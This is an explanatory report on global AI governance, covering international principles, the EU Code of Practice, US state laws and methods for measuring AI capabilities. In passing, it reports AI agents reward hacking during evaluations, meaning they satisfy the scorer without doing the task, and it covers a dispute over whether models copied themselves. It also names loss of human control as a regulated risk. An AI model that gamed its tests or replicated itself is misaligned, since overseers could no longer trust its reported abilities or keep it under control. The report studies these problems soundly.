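# Operationalising, monitoring and forecasting AI progress in global AI governance

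## The global rules for AI and the three functions they lack

Global AI governance is the set of rules, promises and institutions through which states try to manage AI across borders. Most of it dates from 2019 or later, and most of it consists of principles that AI should be safe, fair, transparent and open to human correction. Few of these principles come with a measure, a test or a deadline. To apply them to a technology that changes from month to month, governments have to turn each principle into a duty that somebody can check (operationalisation), keep collecting information about what AI systems can do and who builds them (monitoring), and estimate what later systems will be able to do (forecasting).

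### What governments have agreed

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is the oldest of the intergovernmental texts, and others borrow from it. The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies, and other governments can sign up to its recommendations. This one had 47 adherents, including the European Union, when ministers revised it in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *OECD updates its AI Principles*. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI and five recommendations for governments. Under the safety principle, AI systems should function appropriately and "not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks". The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Adherents make a political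 commitment, not a legal one, and others expect them to do their best to follow it. Within weeks of the text's adoption, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, went further in November 2021 with its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. States apply it voluntarily, and IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries that already use AI for such surveillance. It is also unclear how many states have committed to the Recommendation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says it commits all 194 member states, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex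 to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that the United States had not adopted it after rejoining UNESCO in 2023.

The G7 addressed companies instead of states. Its 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* gives voluntary guidance to developers of the most advanced models. The code's eleven actions include identifying risks, watching for vulnerabilities after release, reporting publicly and securing the systems, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD has since opened a reporting system in which companies can voluntarily describe how they apply the code, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains.

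Only one text in the group is a treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that ratify it are legally bound to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or firms in their territory use AI. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five to enter into force. Its effect on companies will vary because each party chooses how to deal with the private sector. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles and obligations to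 private firms, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

At the first AI summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and China attended, 28 countries agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summit declarations are not binding, although companies have used the meetings to make public promises about testing their models. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, but neither can impose duties on a state or a company. Binding rules come mostly from domestic and regional legislatures, above all the EU, whose rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

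### A regime complex

International organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities, according to Council of Europe figures cited in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023). Most of what they produced is soft law (guidelines, declarations and standards) rather than hard law (treaties and statutes).

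Scholars of international relations call this kind of arrangement a regime complex. A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations on a subject converge. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines a regime complex as a network of three or more regimes on the same subject that have overlapping members and can interfere with each other. Tallberg and colleagues also stress that a regime complex has no central institution or hierarchy. Canada, for example, adheres to the OECD principles, belongs to UNESCO and the G7, and has signed the Council of Europe convention, but no institution can rule on which of these takes precedence.

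The parts have some connections, many of them through the OECD. The G7 built its code on the OECD principles and relies on the OECD to collect the companies' reports. The Council of Europe lists the same principles among the texts its negotiators took into account. But Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, consider these links inadequate because most of the bodies work in isolation, and call the whole a "weak" regime complex.

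Cihon and colleagues reviewed the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements and found mixed evidence on whether a single agency would work better than scattered institutions. Scattered institutions can work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases that climate negotiators were trying to reduce. Taking part in many institutions also costs more, which hurts poor countries and civil society groups first. But central institutions take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A central body must also trade off strict rules against broad membership, because strict rules drive away the powerful states whose participation matters most. If it is badly designed,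 it may block better alternatives.

Roberts and colleagues oppose a central agency for AI. They argue that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model, depends on a shared fear of nuclear weapons and on control of scarce physical materials, and that AI offers neither. The claim about scarce materials is open to challenge. Cihon and colleagues describe the supply of computing power as highly concentrated, and Roberts and colleagues themselves say that few actors have the capacity to develop AI. The claim about shared fear seems harder to dispute. For now, global AI governance has to work with the existing regime complex.

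Its deeper weakness is the content of the agreements. Roberts and colleagues take fairness, a principle that every G20 member supports, and apply it to facial recognition. In the EU, they write, fairness leads to a ban. In China, the authorities cite social stability to permit systems that recognise ethnicity. The contrast is a little too sharp, since the law that the EU finally passed still lets the police use biometric identification for a narrow list of crimes, but it shows that two governments can endorse the same principle and do opposite things without either breaking its word. Agreement on abstract values therefore settles less than it appears to, because governments can still dispute what those values require in a particular case, and the existing texts give little guidance on that.

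### How a frontier model is made

Governments worry most about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The way developers build these models explains why principles alone do so little to constrain them.

A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers that produce nothing useful. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data, cut into small pieces known as tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program compares this with the token that really came next, and the numbers shift slightly so that the right one becomes more probable. This happens trillions of times. Developers track the progress through the pretraining loss, which they calculate on text the model has not seen:

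loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, roughly as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

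In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software, and a person or a program scores the result. Training then makes the behaviour that earned a high score more likely. This does much to turn the broad knowledge gained in pretraining into the ability to complete tasks. Both stages use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

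A developer has to test a finished model to find out what it can do, because nobody specifies its abilities in advance. The standard test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of 500 programming problems, scored by the share that a model solves. Without results of this kind, a government that wants to know whether a model poses an "unreasonable" risk has to start from guesswork.

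### Operationalisation, monitoring and forecasting

Operationalisation means turning a general principle into a duty with a defined measure, test, threshold and responsible person. The threshold is the measured value above which the duty applies. Monitoring is the repeated, systematic collection of information about AI capabilities, resources, use and incidents, by governments or on their behalf. Forecasting means giving estimates with dates, and usually probabilities, that anyone can later check against what happened.

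One example can illustrate all three functions. Suppose lawmakers decide that a model able to break into company computer networks without expert help poses what the OECD calls an "unreasonable" security risk. They require developers to test each model before release on 200 simulated networks, with specified tools and a time limit (the figures here are invented). If the model breaks into more than half of them, the developer must notify a regulator and give access only to customers whose identity it has verified. This rule specifies a measure (the share of networks breached), a test (the 200 simulations), a threshold (50%) and a responsible party (the developer), so people who disagree about what "unreasonable" means can still agree on whether a model passed.

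The duty does little without data. The regulator needs a score for every new model, measured the same way each time, and a way to check that developers ran the test honestly. It needs reports of real break-ins to see whether success on simulated networks predicts success on real ones. It also needs to know roughly what foreign developers are releasing, because attackers can use those models too. Suppose this monitoring shows the best model breaching 5% of the simulated networks two years ago, 15% last year and 30% now.

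Suppose the law takes effect in two years. If the best score keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will reach 60% by then. If the yearly gains themselves keep growing, from 10 and 15 points to 20 and 25, it will reach 75%. Either way, the leading models will already be over the 50% threshold when the law takes effect. The threshold is therefore too low if lawmakers meant to catch only exceptional models, and the law will come too late if they believe that a score of 50% is dangerous. A forecaster could tell them that there is, say, an 80% probability that some model will pass the threshold before the law takes effect, and they could amend the bill before passing it. Delays of this length are ordinary. The EU adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024, and its rules on AI models became enforceable more than two years later.

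Forecasting also depends on the other two functions. The forecast uses three past scores, which exist only because someone collected them and are comparable only because the test stayed the same. If the regulator had switched to harder simulations halfway through, the trend would have broken and the forecast would have lost its basis.

The international instruments contain only parts of what this example provides. The OECD recommendation asks governments to develop internationally comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment, but names none. It also instructs the responsible committee to report on the recommendation within five years of its revision and at least every ten years after that, long enough for many generations of models to come and go. According to the ITU, UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries on its readiness assessment, and CADE's *UNESCO and India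 release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the one India launched at the New Delhi summit. Such assessments examine how well a country is prepared for AI, not what any model can do. The Hiroshima reports deal more directly with developers, but participation is voluntary. None of these instruments requires forecasting. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues suggested that the regime complex could house a "foresight capacity", which they counted among the benefits of a stronger centre.

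### The evidence dilemma

Governments that try to fill these gaps must either act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence and risk acting too late. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, calls this the evidence dilemma.

The case for acting early is partly that legislation takes years, as the EU's did, while a new model may take months. Some steps also cannot be undone. Once a developer has published a model's weights (its internal numbers) for anyone to download, regulators cannot recall the copies. Finally, waiting for the best evidence of a serious danger may mean waiting until the harm has happened.

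People who favour waiting reply that early rules tend to regulate the wrong thing. In the example above, success on simulated networks might predict little about real attacks, because real networks have defenders. The law would then burden harmless models and miss harmful ones, and officials and companies who had built their routines around the test would resist replacing it. Cihon and colleagues were wary of a central institution because it, too, could lock in a poor design.

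Neither side is right in every case, because the evidence needed to justify a duty depends on how much harm the duty would do if it proved mistaken. Weak evidence may be enough to justify requiring developers to report test results, since this imposes little burden, is easy to reverse and produces some of the missing evidence. A ban on releasing a model needs much stronger evidence. One way to combine the two positions is a conditional rule, which lawmakers write now but which takes effect only when a measurement crosses a threshold. Lawmakers then don't have to prove today that a danger exists, but the rule depends heavily on the measurement. If the test understates what a model can do, the duty never takes effect and everyone continues to believe that the rule is working.

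## How a principle becomes a duty that can be checked

Lawmakers have to settle eight things before a principle can bind anyone. In drink-driving law, the principle is that nobody should drive when alcohol has made them dangerous. Interpretation narrows the danger to alcohol in the body, leaving out tiredness and bad temper. The requirement is that no driver may exceed a limit. The measure is grams of alcohol per litre of blood, and the pass mark in most of Europe is 0.5. A test procedure tells the police which device to use and how to calibrate it. The evidence is the recorded reading, the checker is a police officer, and the penalty is a fine or the loss of a licence. The driver and officer would argue about what "drunk" means if there were no pass mark, and about the reading if the device were not calibrated.

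AI rules now have plenty of requirements and some real penalties. What they mostly lack is the pass mark and an agreed test.

### From the OECD principle to the EU Code of Practice

The OECD safety principle applies to every AI system "throughout their entire lifecycle", in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The EU's AI Act is narrower. For the most capable general-purpose models, it regulates only "systemic risk", meaning risk that arises specifically from such models' high-impact capabilities and could affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice that developers can sign, narrows this further to four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale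 cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This completes the interpretation, because an engineer can start looking for these four risks but could not do so for "unreasonable risk".

The requirement comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Developers must evaluate their models, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Following the Code is one way to show compliance. A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

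The Code then requires each signatory to define its own measure of risk. The signatory does this in a safety framework, a document that states which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. For each of the four risks, the framework must define tiers in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

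The Code sets no pass mark. Each company decides which tier is acceptable and explains why. Suppose two companies have models that each break into 40% of a set of simulated networks. A company that has set its limit at 30% must add safeguards before release, while one that has set it at 60% may go ahead. Both comply if they justify their choices and leave an "appropriate" safety margin. The gap was known during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version.

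The many numbers in the final Code concern procedure. A company must give its framework to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, within five business days of confirming it, and must review it at least every 12 months. The Code treats twenty business days as long enough for most evaluations. It comes closest to quantifying danger in the glossary, which describes the outside attackers that a company's security should withstand as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It has no comparable description of how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

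The test procedure is only partly specified. The AI Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools", but the Code sets requirements for how well companies must test without naming a standard test. Companies' efforts to draw out a model's best performance, known as elicitation, must at least match what a realistic attacker could manage, and other researchers must be able to reproduce the results. Two companies could meet these requirements with different tests whose scores can't be compared.

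The remaining steps are stronger. The evidence is a Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. In it, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

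The EU can punish a company for failing to test, failing to report or ignoring its own framework. Punishing a company for setting its limit too high would be much harder, because officials have no common limit to compare it with.

### Why the pass marks and tests are missing

**Values that conflict when measured.** Sometimes a principle allows several reasonable measures that no system can satisfy together. Fairness is the clearest case. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will default on a loan, and refuses everyone the model flags. Four quantities describe how the model treats a group of applicants:

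- p, the base rate: the share of the group who would default
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who really would default
- FNR, the false-negative rate: the share of defaulters the model misses
- FPR, the false-positive rate: the share of reliable payers the model wrongly flags

Arithmetic ties them together. The model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of reliable payers, 1 − p, gives

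FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the bank's model screens two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 would default, and in group B, 200 would. The bank makes sure that the model has the same PPV (0.8) and FNR (0.2) for both groups. In group A, the model flags 400 defaulters and 100 reliable payers. In group B, it flags 160 defaulters and 40 reliable payers. The bank therefore refuses 20% of the reliable payers in group A (100 of 500) but only 5% in group B (40 of 800), so a reliable payer in group A is four times as likely to be refused.

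The bank could instead equalise the false-positive rates. If it raised group B's rate to 20% and left the FNR alone, it would wrongly refuse 160 people in that group as well as the 160 real defaulters, so only half of those flagged would be real defaulters. As long as the base rates differ and the model makes mistakes of both kinds, the bank cannot equalise all three rates. A law that only requires the bank to be fair leaves it to choose which to equalise. This is a political choice, and if legislators don't make it, whoever configures the software will. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found no universally accepted way to turn fairness into a technical requirement, although the AI Act calls on developers of high-risk systems to use data with "appropriate statistical properties" and to reduce bias.

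Reuel and colleagues compared EU, US and Chinese policy documents with the research of the time and repeatedly found requirements that nobody knew how to meet. Several governments demanded evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but for many kinds of risk no evaluation existed, and where one did, researchers disagreed about what it measured. Chinese rules required recommendation services to "actively transmit positive energy", but methods for training values into a model worked only some of the time.

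Some of this has changed. The US government revoked one of the documents, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025, so its testing requirements no longer apply. The EU Code now describes what a competent evaluation involves, and outside organisations regularly test frontier models. But evaluators still do not agree on results. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) describes how researchers at Fudan University concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. A legal limit on self-replication would not have helped in that dispute, because the two teams disagreed about whether the models had crossed it.

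The EU usually fills in technical detail with harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to have complied with the law. Legislators therefore do not have to write test procedures into statutes. The EU AI Act treats the Code of Practice as a stand-in until such a standard is published.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), a European standard takes six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would cut this to four. Even four years looks too slow for AI, since work on a standard finished today would have begun in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use "common specifications", a fallback for cases where no standard is ready.

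The delays have already changed the law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them because the standards and guidance were not ready. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation moved the main date back by 16 months. Some high-risk rules will not apply until August 2028. The standards are still being drafted, and in late November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the organisations that write them. This matters because these unelected bodies may end up deciding what "safe" means in practice.

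Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendment addressed the wrong problem by postponing them instead of reducing them. Finishing the standards would resolve the complaint that they are late but not Raposo's objection, because it would clarify the requirements without reducing them.

The standard must also be one that a regulator has agreed to accept. Such standards are in short supply, even though there are many AI standards overall. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and reports that firms don't know which of the many frameworks and standards to follow.

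Enforcement is also more expensive without a pass mark. An official can compare a score with a limit in minutes, but judging a company's argument for its own limit takes specialists. If ten companies each define tiers for four risks, the AI Office has forty sets of tiers to assess. In a statement accompanying the European Commission text, the independent experts who chaired the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruits actively and pays technical staff far more than governments usually do, although it has no regulation to enforce.

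California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, but News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) found that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that the term "artificial intelligence" already covers, Bello reports. Researchers have used the word for AI that outperforms humans across the board, which does not yet exist. Bello objects that a word which covers all AI can no longer mark the point at which stricter checks should begin. The order's definition does not bind other countries, but Washington has pressed its partners to adopt the term. If they did, an agreement to consult each other before anyone builds superintelligence would apply either to all AI, including spam filters, or to nothing in particular.

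Companies also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons originally referred to a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to make and use them. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that this wording, read very literally, already described its new model, but said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. This is a problem because Anthropic changed a threshold for its own models after it knew the result, even though it may well have been right about the risk and a badly worded threshold should be corrected.

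### Who defines the measure and who checks it

Other governments have divided the work much as the EU has. Public authorities name the harms, and companies decide how to measure them and what level is unacceptable. The rules differ mainly in who checks the result.

| Rules | Who decides how much risk is too much | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, who must justify the choice | External evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
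| California, SB 53 | The developer | State officials, mainly from company disclosures | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | State officials, mainly from company disclosures | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | An independent auditor every year | Penalties close to those of the other two states |
| China, generative AI rules | The state | The developer or a hired assessor, then the internet regulator | No registration, so no public launch |
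| G7 reporting framework | The developer | Nobody | None |
| Paris Call | Nobody | Outside testers "where appropriate" | None |

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. It requires large developers, defined by compute and revenue, to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It is much milder than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and tied fines to the cost of the computing power used in training. SB 53 dropped both provisions, along with a duty to disclose testing.

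New York followed in December 2025 with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, shows that Governor Hochul's late amendments brought the text closer to California's. They removed an audit requirement, among other provisions. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), this followed months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

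Illinois put the audit requirement back with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law as very similar to the other two, except that it is the first in any state to require third-party audits. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from transparency to verification. That is true in a limited sense, because, as NYU Stern notes, the auditor confirms that a company has complied with its own standards. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises modest or vague, since a developer that does most of what it ambitiously promised may fail an audit it would have passed by promising less. The audits will still catch firms that publish a framework and then ignore it, and no other state law requires anyone to check for this.

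California is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer laws. One creates government-approved auditors whom companies may choose to hire, and a court may treat such an audit as relevant but not conclusive in a later lawsuit over harm. The other sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with rules on their independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification. Moses also points out that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that such a law would meet resistance from Washington, where the Justice Department already has a task force aimed at state AI laws.

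China comes closest to a real pass mark. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told providers of public chatbots and similar services to test their models on at least 1,000 sampled questions, and required acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Providers submit the results when they register with the internet regulator. The duty therefore has a measure, a threshold, a procedure and an official who can refuse registration. It works because the state has decided what counts as an acceptable answer, in categories that range from political content to discrimination, and does not have to persuade anyone else. However, the test mostly covers the content of a model's answers and sets no limit on how much the model could help a weapons designer or a hacker. It also applies only to services offered to the public. Bello notes that the final version of China's 2023 rules exempted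 unreleased systems that the draft had covered.

The two international arrangements are the weakest. Under the G7 framework, companies write their own reports and the OECD publishes them. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", a condition that a company could cite to justify doing no testing. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

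### "Trust but verify"

The theory behind the American state laws is "trust but verify", an approach proposed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), by a Carnegie Endowment team, examines how to put it into practice. It argues that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law should let them design their own safety practices but require them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies would then check the companies' claims. The paper presents this as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because lawmakers will later learn from the disclosures which stricter rules they need.

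As a description of where knowledge lies, this is hard to fault. A legislature that had tried to write capability tests in 2023 would probably have written bad ones. As a description of California's present law it is generous, because the state has built much more of the trust than of the verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models, to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, which readers may want to bear in mind, although the recommendations would mean more scrutiny of both companies.)

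Verification can establish that a company ran its tests honestly and reported the true score, but it cannot establish that the score is low enough unless someone other than the company has defined "low enough". Collecting evidence may eventually allow a government to set that limit, but none of the three state laws requires anyone to set it by a certain date.

### Is vague wording a fault?

Many diplomats and lawyers would say that vague wording is deliberate and useful. It lets governments agree when they could not have agreed on a number, and the agreement then lasts as the technology changes. The OECD meant its recommendation to be "flexible enough to stand the test of time". Its five principles were written before most people had heard of generative AI and were kept in the revisions of 2023 and 2024, which is some evidence that the recommendation was flexible enough.

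Precise rules have aged worse than flexible ones. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. A year after the Act was adopted, the chairs of the EU Code were warning that this threshold would soon cover hundreds of models instead of a handful. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A flexible phrase can also make a duty stricter over time. The Code requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art", so companies have to improve their testing as the science improves, without any amendment to the Code.

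These are good arguments for vague principles, but weaker ones for leaving the duties derived from them vague too. Many vague legal standards, such as the duty to take reasonable care, work because courts gradually establish what they require over thousands of cases. Frontier AI has few developers and almost no court decisions, and for the worst risks nobody wants to wait for an accident to lead to one. Companies therefore decide what a principle requires until a regulator or court does. Even "state of the art" depends heavily on the companies, since they carry out much of the testing that defines it.

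Legislators can also avoid choosing between a vague statute and a rigid one. They can put the principle in the law, require a named body to publish the measure and the pass mark by a fixed date, and let it revise both on a schedule. Governments could then disagree about the pass mark without reopening the principle. The chairs of the EU Code asked for something similar, with a review about every two years and emergency updates in rare cases. If officials don't set and revise the pass marks, companies will keep doing so each time they rewrite their frameworks.

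## How the capabilities of AI models are measured

Before officials compare a score with a limit, they need to know how the tester produced the score. The hypothetical 50% limit for simulated break-ins works only if a score of 50% means much the same for every model, and if a model that scored 40% could not have scored 80% with better tools or more time. Testers have become fairly good at ranking models, but they are much less good at establishing how close a model is to a particular danger, which is what lawmakers usually want to know.

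### From the task to the claim

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark down into its parts, using GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. The conclusion that a high-scoring model can reason mathematically is a further claim, which could be wrong even if every answer was right, for instance because the model saw the problems during training.

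Benchmark designers now try to make tasks more like real work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one such task from a benchmark called GDPval. The model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to write a quote for a client, using a spreadsheet of prices and World Health Organization standards that it must find online. A program could check the total, but a person has to judge whether the client could use the quote.

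The next step is elicitation. A frontier model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs its commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. METR, a non-profit that specialises in testing AI agents, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger, separate set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Keeping the sets separate prevents staff from tuning the scaffold to the tasks that count towards the result.

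Agents' scores need checking because an agent sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. They also check whether the agent ran out of tokens, since a failure for that reason would be weak evidence about its ability. The runs take about a day in theory, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks. The EU Code treats twenty business days as enough for most evaluations, which leaves limited time for repairs and reruns.

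### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can separate models only within a narrow range of ability, because strong models get nearly everything right on an easy benchmark and weak models get nearly everything wrong on a hard one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams.

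The formula is

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, a(C − D) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.966, so the expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.966)), or about 72%. On WeirdML, a(C − D) is 0.368 and the expected score is about 59%. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

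Researchers know only the scores and have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. A computer adjusts all these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of all possible pairings of model and benchmark. Despite the missing scores, researchers can compare models that took different tests. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, B's results link A to C.

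The resulting numbers have no natural zero, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On this scale, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Both are clearly ahead of GPT-5, but these figures don't show which of the two is better. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval for Fable 5 spans more than five months of progress. Any law that uses an index value has to allow for this uncertainty.

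The method is simple, but for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its fitted formula accounts for about 81% of the variation in results on average. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the index to measure how far the papers' models were behind the frontier. The audit's first two results kept the same direction with a different index.

A single overall score can hide differences that matter to regulators. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An official worried about agents that write and break software would therefore rank Fable 5.1 higher, despite its lower overall score.

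The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that developers may report only flattering results, so it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Developers can also train their models for particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers who publish their models' weights train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the gap between their models and closed ones is wider than it looks.

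### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would need to do the task. Time is a more familiar unit than points on an index. A minister cannot tell what a model can do from an index value of 162.

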